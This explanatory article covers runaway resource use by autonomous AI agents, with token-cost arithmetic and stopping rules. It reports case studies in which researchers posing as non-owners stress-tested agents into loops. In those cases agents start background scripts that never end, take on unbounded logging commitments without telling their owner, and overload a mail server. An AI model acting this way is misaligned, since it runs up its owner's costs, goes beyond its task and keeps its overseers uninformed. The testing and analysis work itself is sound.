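# Runaway resource use in autonomous AI agents: full disks, endless monitoring and conversations that do not end

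## How an agent runs and what it can use up

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it tools, such as a command shell, files, email and the web, and lets it use them over many steps without a person approving each one. People use agents to repair software, sort mail, watch a website for changes or keep records. Some tasks, such as "log everything", "keep an eye on this folder" or "check until you are certain", have no natural end, and an agent given one can keep working and using resources long after the work has stopped being useful to anyone. This failure is called runaway resource use. It can happen because nothing in an agent's basic design guarantees that it will stop, and it can leave the owner with a large bill, a full disk, or a machine too busy for its other jobs.

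### The cycle and what ends it

A language model only turns text into text, so the program around it has to run any command it requests. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual page for a software kit that runs the company's Claude models as agents, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns text, tool requests, or both. The program runs the requested tools, adds their results to the conversation and calls the model again. A turn is one call to the model plus the tool actions it triggers.

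In Anthropic's example, an agent is told to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn it runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files, and on the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which all pass. Its fourth response is a sentence reporting the fix. Because that response contains no tool request, the program has nothing to run and the loop ends.

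A run normally ends when the model produces output that calls no tools. The program does not check whether the task is finished, so a run can stop with the work half done or continue for as long as the model keeps calling tools. An error, a person's intervention, or a limit enforced by software outside the model can also end it. Anthropic's kit offers limits on turns and on money, but sets neither by default. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks, but warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and recommends setting a budget for agents in real use.

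### Context and compaction

The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so on every turn the program has to resend the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, and every earlier message, tool request and result. All this text is called the context, and its maximum size is the context window. Providers measure the context in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and charge by the token. A long file or a command that produces a lot of output can add thousands of tokens in a single turn, and they stay in the context on later turns.

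When the context nears the maximum, most agent programs shorten it by compaction, replacing older messages with a summary. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw, the agent program used as the example below, also reserves some tokens for the model's reply. Compaction lets a run continue when it would otherwise no longer fit in the context, but the summary may omit an early instruction, including one about when to stop.

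An agent can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own new conversation. Only the sub-agent's final answer returns to the first agent, so the first agent's context stays small. The owner still pays for every call the sub-agent makes.

### Timers, schedules and memory files in OpenClaw

An agent can stay active after a run ends. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to the UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it runs as a single long-lived process, the Gateway, which connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord to a language model. That model can run at a commercial provider or on the user's own machine. The Gateway stays on when the owner is away, and it has two ways of starting a turn without a message from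 anyone.

A heartbeat is a turn that a timer starts so that the agent can check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connect through certain kinds of Anthropic login. At each heartbeat, the program sends the model a fixed prompt telling it to read the checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it, and answer with a set code word if nothing needs attention. The program hides that answer, so the owner doesn't see heartbeats that found nothing, even though each one costs as much as any other full turn. The program skips the call to the model if the checklist file exists but is empty, but heartbeats continue if someone deletes the file. To turn them off, the owner can set the interval to zero or use the program's command for disabling them.

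The other is the scheduled job, which OpenClaw calls a cron job after the Unix scheduler. It starts at a set time ("send a morning briefing at 7") and can run in its own session, separate from the main conversation. Neither mechanism by itself keeps an agent working indefinitely. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents in a laboratory for two weeks. They found that scheduled turns often failed to run, and that the agents hardly ever used them to pursue a goal without explicit instructions from a person.

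An agent can also use the shell to start an ordinary program and leave it running in the background. The operating system runs the program, so it uses no tokens, and it continues after the agent's turn ends. In the laboratory study, a request to monitor a file left two scripts looping on the server with no stopping condition. A limit on the agent's turns would not stop such scripts, because they run without using any turns.

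OpenClaw's memory consists of text files. According to its *Memory Overview*, the model "remembers" only what the agent saves to disk. On every turn, OpenClaw loads several files into the context, with operating instructions, the agent's persona and notes about the user. In private conversations, it also loads a memory file of lasting facts and preferences. The agent keeps an append-only log file for each date. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw runs an extra, silent turn for the model to write down anything that should be kept.

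It is less clear how much of the logs returns to the context. According to OpenClaw's documentation, notes from today and yesterday load automatically, but Shapira and colleagues, who worked with a version from February 2026, concluded that loading probably depended on an instruction in one of the files. Either way, a log that returns to the context takes up disk space, and the owner also pays for its text again on each turn that includes it. By default, OpenClaw cuts off each instruction file at 20,000 characters, so one file can add only about 5,000 tokens of English text to a turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

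### What runs out, and who pays

| Resource | What uses it up | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and money | Every model call, including heartbeats that find nothing | The holder of the account with the model provider |
| Elapsed time | Long chains of turns, slow tools, waiting and retrying | Whoever needs the result, and any task queued behind the run |
| Processor and working memory | Shell commands and background processes; the model too, if it runs locally | The owner or renter of the machine, and every other program on it |
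| Disk space | Logs, memory files, downloads, mail attachments | The owner of the disk, and other programs that can no longer write to it |
| Context window | Conversation history, tool results, instruction files | The task itself, which loses detail to compaction |
| Request quotas of outside services | Searches, emails, repeated checks of a website | The account holder and anyone sharing the account; the service carries the load |

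An agent in a shared chat channel may take a task from a stranger and run it on its owner's account, so the owner pays for someone else's request. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues count even pointless, harmless requests as exploitation of the owner.

A run also uses up time, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. OpenClaw handles one run at a time in each session, so a long run can hold up the messages behind it. By default, the program aborts an attempt after 48 hours, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Each fallback model the owner has configured starts with a fresh 48 hours. This default does little to help an owner discover a problem the same day.

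### Why long runs cost more than in proportion

Since the program sends the whole context on each turn, a long conversation is paid for many times over. Let the fixed part of the context (instructions and tool descriptions) be s tokens, and let each turn add k tokens of requests and results. The first call then sends s + k tokens, the second s + 2k, and the last of n calls s + nk. Added up, the input over n turns is

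n·s + k·n(n + 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second grows roughly with its square. If s is 5,000, about one OpenClaw instruction file at full length, and k is 1,000, a ten-turn run sends 50,000 + 55,000 = 105,000 tokens, and a hundred-turn run sends 500,000 + 5,050,000 = 5.55 million. The hundredth call alone sends 105,000 tokens, as many as the whole ten-turn run. Ten times as many turns therefore use about 53 times as many tokens.

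At an assumed price of 5 dollars per million input tokens, a round number and not any provider's quoted price, the input for the ten-turn run costs 53 cents and the input for the hundred-turn run costs 27.75 dollars. The text that the model writes costs extra, but that cost grows only in proportion to the number of turns if the replies stay about the same length.

Prompt caching lowers the bill. The provider stores the processed form of the opening text that successive calls share, and charges less when that text is sent again. Anthropic's kit automatically caches the standing instructions, tool descriptions and project instruction file, which stay the same between calls. The saving depends heavily on how much of the text is cached. The figures here use another assumed price, a tenth of the full rate for cached tokens. If the cache covers only the fixed 5,000 tokens, the hundred-turn run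 still costs 25.52 dollars, because nearly all of the expense comes from the history. If it also covers the repeated history, the cost drops to 3.25 dollars, which is still 27 times the 12 cents that a ten-turn run costs. Because the match has to start at the beginning of the text, an agent that edits its own instruction file loses the discount on everything after the edit until the new version is cached.

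Compaction also slows the growth of the total cost. Once the context has filled the window, each summary shortens it and it fills up again, so the cost of a turn stays below a ceiling and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns from then on. The window limits the size of each call but not the number of calls, so an agent that compacts whenever it needs to can in principle continue for as long as someone pays.

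The same arithmetic applies to heartbeats, which use tokens even when an agent has nothing to do. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it carries the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, carrying the full history uses about 4.8 million tokens, which cost the owner $24 at the assumed price, before any caching. Fresh sessions use at most 240,000 tokens a day, which cost no more than $1.20 on the same basis. The owner has to switch on the fresh-session setting.

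### What makes a run a runaway

A runaway is resource use that continues without useful progress and that no effective limit will end. High cost or long duration alone does not make a job a runaway. An agent that summarises ten thousand documents with an expensive model may cost far more than its owner expected, but it stops after the last document, and a cheaper model or fewer documents would have lowered the bill. An agent that spends two days moving a database is still making progress if fewer tables remain each hour. An agent that keeps rereading the same page under a cap of 30 turns makes no progress, but it stops after wasting those 30 turns. Without that cap or any other effective limit, it would be a runaway.

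Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for program code in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They define an "infinite agentic loop" as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tools or other agents without an effective condition for ending it. They stress that repetition is normal, since every agent works by it, and that a loop counts as a failure only if no firm limit covers the path that repeats. In one program they examined, the code calls the model again whenever its reply requests a web search, and appends each exchange to the history, so every pass is larger than the last. The loop probably ends most of the time, but only the model's output can end it, and they do not accept that as a limit. Their definition covers failures that an analyst can find in the source code. The word "runaway" also includes an agent that achieves nothing for reasons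 the code does not reveal.

Progress is the difficult part of the definition because software can measure activity much more easily. OpenClaw can flag a session as stalled when it detects no recent progress, but it counts events such as a reply, a tool call or a change of status as progress. An agent that runs the same useless command every minute produces these events continually. Distinguishing it from an agent that is making progress requires a measure specific to the task, such as the number of tests still failing or files still to be copied. An instruction to "keep watching" provides no such measure.

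## What agents did when told to record, monitor and relay

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues published eleven case studies from this work. Two concern wasted resources, one through loops and the other through storage. A third, about an agent under social pressure, shows why an agent may be unable to stop replying even after it says it will stop.

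Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, with 20 GB of storage. Ash and Flux, the agents in the looping tests, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira, the agents in the storage test, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the study did not compare the two models on the same task. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and controlled it. Most of the requests described here came from non-owners, who had no authority over the agent but could reach it by email or on the chat service Discord.

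The researchers had loosened OpenClaw's default settings, giving their agents unrestricted use of the shell, in some cases with administrator rights, and access to every tool. They also deliberately let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security guidance warns against. An ordinary owner could easily do this by mistake. Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* points out that the documentation assumes a single trusted operator, but that nothing prevents several people from controlling the same agent.

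Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each. They did not try to measure how often these failures happen, and they did not document every attempt that produced no failure, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the published cases. Owners can still learn from the cases which kinds of request are risky and what an agent may leave behind.

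### The false alarm over Flux

The looping tests grew out of a mistaken belief that some of the agents were stuck in an endless loop. The agents kept replying to one another until their owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers later found that a person had stepped in every few messages and made them write more.

The owner had seen a long exchange between agents and assumed that it was sustaining itself. To know, the owner would have had to check what started each turn, because an agent's reply looks much the same whether a person or another agent prompted it. The researchers still found the idea interesting enough to try four times to produce a real loop. Flux took part in two of the attempts, so it must have been running again by then.

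### Watching files

In the mildest test, a non-owner asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, its own heartbeat checklist, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked again at increasing intervals and stopped after about three minutes, reporting that the files were stable.

This request included a stopping condition but did not specify how long the files had to stay unchanged. The model used three minutes, which was sensible. A different run might have used another period, because three minutes without changes is weak evidence that a scheduled job won't update a file again. An agent that required stronger evidence could have kept checking for as long as the job kept running.

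The non-owner next asked Ash to write the time of its last check into the checklist and to monitor the same file for staleness, so that every check would change the file it was monitoring. The researchers had designed this request to trap Ash in a loop. Ash instead wrote two shell scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, and announced "Setup Complete!" It left both scripts running in the background with no condition for ending.

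An owner who looked only at the agent's turns would have seen a short, successful job. The case report gives no figures for the processor time or disk space that the scripts used, but a small script that occasionally writes one line needs very little of either. It may still cost the owner money in less obvious ways. OpenClaw includes the checklist in the context, so a timestamp that keeps changing can lose the owner the caching discount on any text that follows it. A checklist that always contains something may also stop OpenClaw from skipping heartbeats, which it does when the file is empty.

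The non-owner then asked what would happen if Ash did the same for ten files. Ash correctly warned that this would waste resources, make scripts compete for the same logs and files, and create processes that would be hard to manage or kill later. But it left the two existing scripts running, did not ask whether anyone had wanted permanent monitoring, and offered to build a version that would scale better. Ash could describe the danger without changing its behaviour, so asking an agent about runaway processes is a poor way to find out whether it will cause one.

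### Conversations between agents

In the third test, the non-owner asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux received its own messages back through the shared channel, labelled with its user ID, and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It wrote that the two were either one agent in two sessions or copies made from the same files, and began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's.

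Ash posted a correct diagnosis, that Flux was mistaking its own messages for someone else's, but did nothing about it. After about six minutes Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. No software limit had stopped it. The exchange used few resources, and its more serious consequence was probably the exposure of source code in a public channel.

In the fourth test, each agent was told to respond to every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question, so every reply required another. The non-owner opened with a question about how agents coordinate. Without being asked, the agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

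Published accounts conflict on how long the exchange lasted. An earlier version of the paper reported that it ran for nine days or more, used about 60,000 tokens, and ended after the owner intervened. In what appears to be the later version, Shapira and colleagues report that it lasted about an hour on 8 February and that the agents ended it themselves by stopping their relay jobs. This version omits the token count. The shorter duration is probably more accurate, because the revised case report links to chat and session logs. Bau Lab's *Suggestions*, a page from the Northeastern University laboratory behind the project, also invites corrections based on checking the paper against such logs. The case report does not explain why the earlier version reported nine days, but that figure should be treated as withdrawn.

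The correction makes the result a much weaker example of a runaway, because the conversation lasted an hour rather than nine days and the agents ended it without an owner's help. The task still had no stopping rule, and the agents just happened to stop this time. In their discussion, Shapira and colleagues still refer to "resource exhaustion via infinite loops", but the only endless loops in the four tests were Ash's two shell scripts. They also conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing. That is hard to accept for three minutes of file checks that ended cleanly, and the case report includes no measurements to support it.

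It is also unclear what happened to Flux's polling job. Shapira and colleagues say that the agents stopped their relay jobs, but also list an indefinite scheduled job among the permanent changes to the owner's server. Either the polling job was not among the jobs the agents stopped, or the description of it as permanent is out of date. The relay took place two days before an upgrade on 10 February, and until then scheduled jobs in OpenClaw often failed to run. The same instruction might have kept agents busy for longer with a working scheduler.

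Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges and escalating token use across seven frameworks for running several agents together. The relay is best read as a mild case of this known problem.

### What 60,000 tokens would have cost

The paper no longer includes the 60,000-token figure. At the price assumed earlier, 5 dollars per million input tokens, 60,000 tokens would cost 30 cents, or about 3 cents a day over nine days.

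The figure almost certainly left out the text that the program resends on every turn, and probably counted only the new messages. In the earlier example, the context has 5,000 fixed tokens and grows by 1,000 tokens a turn. One agent sends 30,000 tokens in four turns, so two agents would reach 60,000 after four turns each. Designing a protocol and writing a skill file must have taken the two agents more than eight turns in total.

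Suppose, then, that the agents wrote 200 messages of 300 tokens each, which also makes 60,000. Each agent would have made 100 calls to the model, and its context would have grown by 600 tokens per call, half from its own message and half from the other agent's. By the cumulative formula, each agent would have sent

100 × 5,000 + 600 × (100 × 101)/2 = 3.53 million tokens

The two together would have sent 7.06 million tokens, costing about $35 before any caching. If each reply had instead run in a fresh session with only the latest 600 tokens of conversation, the 200 calls would have sent 1.12 million tokens and cost about $5.60. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the actual bill, but they show that the calculated cost of the same conversation can be $0.30 or $35, depending on which tokens are counted. An owner reading a token total on a dashboard should check whether it includes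 the repeated context.

Even the higher sum is small compared with the agents' ordinary use. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an interactive record of three of the agents, lists 4,838 turns and 2,489 tool calls for Ash on 1 February. The page does not define a turn, and it may count tool results separately. If only half of those turns were calls to the model, and each sent only 5,000 tokens, Ash would have used about 12 million tokens that day, about 200 times the figure once given for the relay. An owner watching only for high spending would have noticed that day's use but missed the relay.

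### A growing memory file and a failed mail server

In the storage test, a non-owner politely asked the agents Doug and Mira, in separate conversations, to remember all of their exchanges with her. Her request included no end date or size limit for the record. Each agent created a memory file for her and added every later exchange to it. Their owner, who was monitoring the server, saw storage use rise after each interaction, but neither agent told him about the commitment it had made.

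The case report doesn't give the size the files reached, but they were probably tiny compared with the disk, because text takes up little space. One long essay by Doug and Mira in Bau Lab's record of the agents' writing is 44,000 bytes, and a 20 GB volume could hold about 450,000 documents of that size. A record of conversations could take up too much of an agent's context long before it filled the disk.

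These agents also kept extensive records without a non-owner's encouragement. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes them using "aggressive file-based logging" to make up for a model that retains nothing between sessions, and its profile of Flux describes an agent that documents everything obsessively. According to the lab's records, Ash, Doug and Mira made 707 edits to text files over 22 days, only 77 of them in sessions connected with a case study. The non-owner's request therefore added to a habit that OpenClaw's memory system already encourages.

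Attachments did far more damage than text. The same non-owner sent more than ten emails in a row, each with a file of about 10 MB, and after the tenth the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. Shapira and colleagues call this a denial of service, meaning that the emails had made the server unavailable to its legitimate users. The test ended there because the non-owner was using only email.

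The disk is unlikely to have been the cause. Ten attachments of 10 MB add up to 100 MB, which is 0.5% of a 20 GB volume, or about 0.7% once email encoding has made them a third larger. Filling an empty volume would take about 2,000 messages at 10 MB each. Unless the volume was nearly full beforehand, something else failed first. The agents used Proton Mail accounts through a small bridge program, so the weak point could have been the bridge, its working memory or a quota on the account. The case report does not identify it. A large disk gives an owner little protection if the system reaches a smaller limit elsewhere first.

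According to its caption, one log linked to this case shows Doug identifying email attachments as a way to cause a denial of service. The caption is dated 4 February, but it is unclear from the caption whether this happened before or after the server failed. If it was before, then Doug, like Ash in its answer about ten files, described a risk without acting on it.

### WIRED's account of a full disk

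WIRED gave a more dramatic account of the same research in a report that the website Claw Times dates to 25 March 2026. In this account, an agent copied large files until its disk was full and it could no longer remember conversations, and other agents fell into conversational loops that wasted hours of computing. De Boer's summary in *AI Agents Crumble Under Guilt Trips, Northeastern Study Reveals* presents the copying as a response to guilt-tripping.

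The loss of memory is plausible, because an OpenClaw agent cannot add to its memory files when the disk is full. It could still read its old notes and the text in its current context, but it would permanently lose anything it had failed to save once compaction shortened the context or a new session began. The owner might not notice until they asked the agent about a recent conversation.

WIRED's details do not match the published storage test. Shapira and colleagues describe memory files and email attachments, but no copying of large files, full disk or loss of memory. A mail server that fails after 100 MB of attachments and a disk that fills up with copies are different failures with different remedies. WIRED may have described an event that the researchers observed but left out of the case study, or the storage test may have changed in the retelling, and the published case report does not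 show which.

WIRED's "hours" of wasted computing are also hard to match with the paper, because the two conversations in its looping tests lasted about six minutes and about an hour. Two agents running for an hour each would make two hours of agent time, but WIRED may equally have drawn on the older nine-day figure or on incidents not in the paper. The full disk is therefore a reported and technically plausible event that owners should plan for, but the evidence for it is weaker than for a case with a published method and logs.

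### Replies that the agent could not stop

In one of the study's clearest loops, which involved no attack, an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. The instruction included no way to mark a message as finished. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, then restricted it to unread messages. They took several days to sort out this and similar gaps. Shapira and colleagues do not report how many duplicate replies the agent sent. An owner can easily make this mistake, because a human assistant would understand the original instruction without further explanation.

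Ash published a report on its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained on Discord, rejected every remedy Ash offered and finally demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed to leave, although only a server administrator could remove it. It then announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it responded again when someone new addressed it.

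The announcements could not have worked, because a message to an OpenClaw agent starts a turn regardless of what the model has written. Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, and Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without an explicit way to opt out. Better wording would not have saved the owner money either. The program has to call the model before the model can refuse or decide to stay silent, and that call uses the same context as one that produces a useful answer.

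While Ash was promising to leave, it also turned away people who had nothing to do with the dispute, and its owner paid for turns that consisted of refusals. This went on for more than an hour, until the owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

The relay between Ash and Flux had ended differently because scheduled jobs drove it, and the agents had the tools to stop those jobs. In the dispute with Alex, other people's messages started Ash's turns. Ash could write that the conversation was over, but only someone who controlled the server or the program could stop the messages from reaching it.

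## Giving a task an end: stopping rules for logging, monitoring, checking and conversation

The non-owner who asked Doug and Mira to remember everything gave no end date, and the instruction that started the conversation between Ash and Flux didn't allow for a last message. Both requests lacked a stopping rule, the condition under which a task counts as finished or given up. An owner can usually write one in a few sentences. It should cover scope, frequency, an expiry date, a condition for success and a condition for giving up. The condition for giving up is easy to forget, but without it an agent has no reason to stop when success turns out to be impossible.

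A stopping rule is only text, and the model may misread it or lose it when its context is compacted. Owners therefore also need limits that software enforces, though an agent with a good rule seldom reaches them.

### A test from program theory

A loop must end if some whole number falls on every pass and cannot go below zero. If the number starts at 20, there can be at most 20 passes. Computer scientists call such a number a loop variant and use it to prove that code stops. An agent's owner can apply the same test to an instruction in plain English by looking for a number that must be smaller each time the agent starts another pass.

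A limit on the number of checks or replies is simple to apply, since each check or reply uses one up. A time limit needs more care. A one-hour deadline stops the loop only if something compares it with the clock on every pass, and an agent may fit hundreds of quick passes into the hour. If the agent has to wait five minutes before each pass, it can make at most 12. Neither limit controls how long a single pass takes. An agent that hangs on a slow command never reaches the point where the limit is checked, so each pass needs its own time limit.

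A quantity fails the test if it can rise during the task. The number of unread messages falls when the agent answers one but rises when somebody writes, and the number of failing tests can go up after a bad edit. The owner can repair such a task by setting the list at the start ("the 40 messages unread at nine o'clock") or by limiting the number of attempts. Remaining doubt also fails, because it can halve on every pass, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, without ever reaching zero, which is why the test requires whole numbers.

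### Record everything

New events keep arriving, so an agent told to record everything never runs out of things to record. Its own work is among them, and an agent that logs every action would have to log the writing of the log. A version that ends might read:

> Until Friday at 17:00, add one line of at most 200 characters to decisions.md for each decision we make in this chat. Do not log your own actions. On Friday, send me the file and stop. If you reach 50 lines before then, or if writing to the file fails twice, stop and tell me.

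The falling quantity is the number of lines left. The file can hold at most 10,000 characters, about 2,500 tokens of English, so the owner also knows the most the file can add to a turn if its contents go back into the context. Telling the agent to always ask its owner before accepting a task that lasts beyond the day would guard against unreported commitments like Doug and Mira's.

### Keep watching

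"Keep watching" describes an activity without a result, so nothing the agent sees can complete it. For a software build, an owner could write instead:

> Check the build every ten minutes. When it has passed or failed, tell me and stop. If three checks in a row return an error, tell me and stop. At 18:00 today, report the latest status and stop.

Given at noon, this instruction allows at most 36 checks.

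Open-ended monitoring costs money even when the heartbeats are idle. If each heartbeat uses 50,000 input tokens, half of OpenClaw's estimate for one with the full history, 48 heartbeats a day use 2.4 million. That costs $12 a day at the price assumed earlier, or $360 over 30 days. If one heartbeat a week finds something useful, the owner has paid $84 for 336 heartbeats to get that one result.

Caching may not help much. Anthropic mentions a prompt cache that expires after five minutes, and heartbeats half an hour apart would miss it unless other activity kept the cache active. *Cost Management*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, reports that user Benjamin De Kraker's heartbeat used up a $20 balance overnight by checking whether it was daytime, at $0.75 a check. Reading the computer's clock would have provided the same information for free. The story is second-hand, but the numbers are consistent,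 since $20 pays for 26 such checks, or about 13 hours at the default interval.

Newer versions of OpenClaw run heartbeats as ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation still starts with a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes, but an owner can delete it and it will not come back after a restart. Owners who keep the check can reduce its cost.

| Arrangement | Model calls a day | Input tokens a day | Cost a day |
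|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, day and night | 48 | 2.4 million | $12.00 |
| Every 30 minutes, from 9:00 to 22:00 | 26 | 1.3 million | $6.50 |
| Every two hours, day and night | 12 | 600,000 | $3.00 |
| A script checks, and wakes the model for two changes a day | 2 | 100,000 | $0.50 |

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) advises owners to match the interval between checks to how often the thing being monitored changes. When nobody knows how often that is, the agent can start with short waits and lengthen them. An agent that waits one minute, then two, then four, up to a ceiling of an hour, makes 28 checks in a day, compared with 1,440 if it checks every minute. However, once the waits reach an hour, it may not notice a change until up to an hour after it happens.

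Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose its own waits between one minute and one hour, and OpenClaw lets the owner set the shortest and longest wait that an agent may propose. Longer waits reduce resource use but don't end the loop, because they don't limit the number of checks. When a task in Claude Code is waiting on background work, the program prompts the model to check on it, at first after 30 minutes and then at growing intervals. Anthropic notes that earlier versions did not cap these check-ins in an idle session. The current version allows three before it waits for the user to write again.

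**Expiry dates.** Recurring jobs inside a Claude Code session run one last time after seven days and then delete themselves. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A job that runs every ten minutes can still run 1,008 times in a week, which would cost $252 at 50,000 tokens per run. An owner who needs an answer by tonight should set the job to expire tonight.

Some monitoring tasks, such as telling a user when a backup is done, don't need repeated checks. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a suitable job, which runs once when a particular command finishes and then disables itself.

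A short ordinary program can do the checking and call the model only when something has changed. In OpenClaw, the script compares what it finds with a saved record of the previous state and reports whether to start a model turn. It can run as often as every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, without using any tokens. Calling the model on the same schedule, at 50,000 tokens per call, would cost $720 a day.

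An alert that needs no interpretation can be sent without using the model. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs*, part of the manual for the company's Hermes agent, gives the example of a script that checks every five minutes whether a machine has used over 85% of its working memory. Whatever the script prints goes to the owner's phone as a message, and if it prints nothing, the owner gets no message.

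A script that crashes or times out may also produce no output, so the owner may think nothing is wrong. Hermes sends an error alert in that case. OpenClaw's documentation warns about the problem but leaves the person who writes the script to handle it. Running an OpenClaw job by hand skips the script by default and starts the model anyway, so doing so doesn't show whether the check works.

**Read-only checks.** If a watcher's own checks count as changes, it will always find a change, which was the problem in Ash's timestamp task. OpenClaw advises making these scripts read-only and leaving any action to the turn that follows. The watcher's notes and logs should be stored outside the folder it watches. Even then, if the turn fails, OpenClaw does not save the new state, so the next check may find the same change and trigger another turn. The stopping rule should therefore count failed turns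 as well as failed checks.

### Check until certain

No number of checks produces certainty, so an agent that takes this instruction literally always has a reason to check again. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the harm that repeated reviewing can do. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased his chats. While he spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection, the agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home.

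OpenAI charged him just under $500 in about a hundred automatic top-ups of $5, on some days more than 20. He had never set a limit on the top-ups, and nothing stopped the agent or alerted him in time. Codex told him that it had taken the prompt "too literally", though Codex had also written the prompt. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything and Albergotti does not quote the prompt.

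How many passes are worth paying for? Suppose that a piece of work contains N faults and that each pass finds any remaining fault with probability p. The share of faults that survives k passes is (1 − p)^k. If finding a fault is worth v, the next pass should gain

N · v · p · (1 − p)^k

and the agent should stop when this falls below c, the cost of a pass. Take ten faults, an even chance of finding each one, $4 saved per fault found and $1 per pass.

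| Pass | Faults it should find | Value | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | $20.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | $10.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 | $5.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | $2.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.31 | $1.25 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.16 | $0.63 | 0.16 |

The sixth pass costs more than it is expected to save, so the agent should stop after five. An owner who insists on being 99% sure that no fault remains needs ten passes, and the second five cost another $5 but are expected to save about $1.20. If a missed fault would cost thousands of dollars, the same formula allows many more passes but still sets a limit. In practice, each pass also costs more as the context grows.

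The calculation treats every pass as a fresh attempt, so it overestimates what later passes will find when the same model does all the checking. A model that misreads a line once is likely to misread it again, particularly if its first reading is still in the context. Suppose the model has a five-in-six chance of finding each of six faults on every pass and no chance of finding the other four. The first pass still finds five on average, but the second finds 0.83 instead of 2.5, and the third finds too little to justify its $1 cost. After five passes, about four faults remain, compared with 0.31 in the table. The later passes find nothing because the model has already found every fault it can, and an owner could easily conclude that no faults remain.

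*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) summarises earlier findings that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also cites findings that when one model both produces and grades an answer, the scores it gives can rise while the quality stalls or falls. A reviewing agent that also edits can add faults. If each pass fixes half of the remaining faults and adds a quarter of a fault on average, the expected number settles at half a fault, however long the agent continues.

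Shapira and colleagues cite two newer studies of why models repeat themselves. Pipis and colleagues (2025) traced loops in reasoning models to an aversion to the harder but correct next step, and Duan and colleagues (2026) attribute circular reasoning to attention patterns that reinforce themselves. These findings make it plausible that an agent would reread a file, which is easy, when it ought to make a decision. However, both studies concern loops within a model's reasoning, and neither measures how much a fifth review of a document adds.

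A different kind of check is therefore usually worth more than another pass of the same kind. Macedo ranks checks by how far an owner can rely on them without supervision. A test with a fixed right answer comes first, followed by a rule that software can apply, a delayed result from real use, another model's opinion and a person's approval. Approval ranks last because it means that a person is supervising, not because people judge worse than models. An instruction along these lines might read:

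> Review each of the 40 files on this list once and tick it off in review.md. Then run the test script. If it passes, stop. If it fails, fix the first fault and run it again, up to five runs in all. If two runs in a row show the same failure, or the fifth run fails, stop and send me the output. Stop at 17:00 in any case.

The written list matters because an agent that loses its place after compaction may otherwise start again from the first file.

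### Keep replying

Two parties who must each answer every message can never finish a conversation, because the last message would also need a reply. Email users met this problem decades ago, when two people on holiday each had a program that replied to every message with an absence notice.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard known as RFC 3834, sets out the remedy. A program that replies automatically should mark its message as automatic in a header field called Auto-Submitted, and should not reply to a message that carries such a mark. When both programs comply, the exchange ends with the first absence notice. Because some programs leave out the mark, Moore also recommends sending the same notice to the same sender only once in several days, with seven days as the default. At that default, a program sends at most about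 52 notices a year to a correspondent that never stops writing.

Moore also recommends that an automatic reply have only one recipient. This guards against what programmers call sorcerer's apprentice mode, in which one message triggers several, each of which triggers several more. The same thing can happen with agents in a shared channel. If three agents each answer everything the others post, one agent's message draws two replies, those draw four, and the tenth round adds 1,024.

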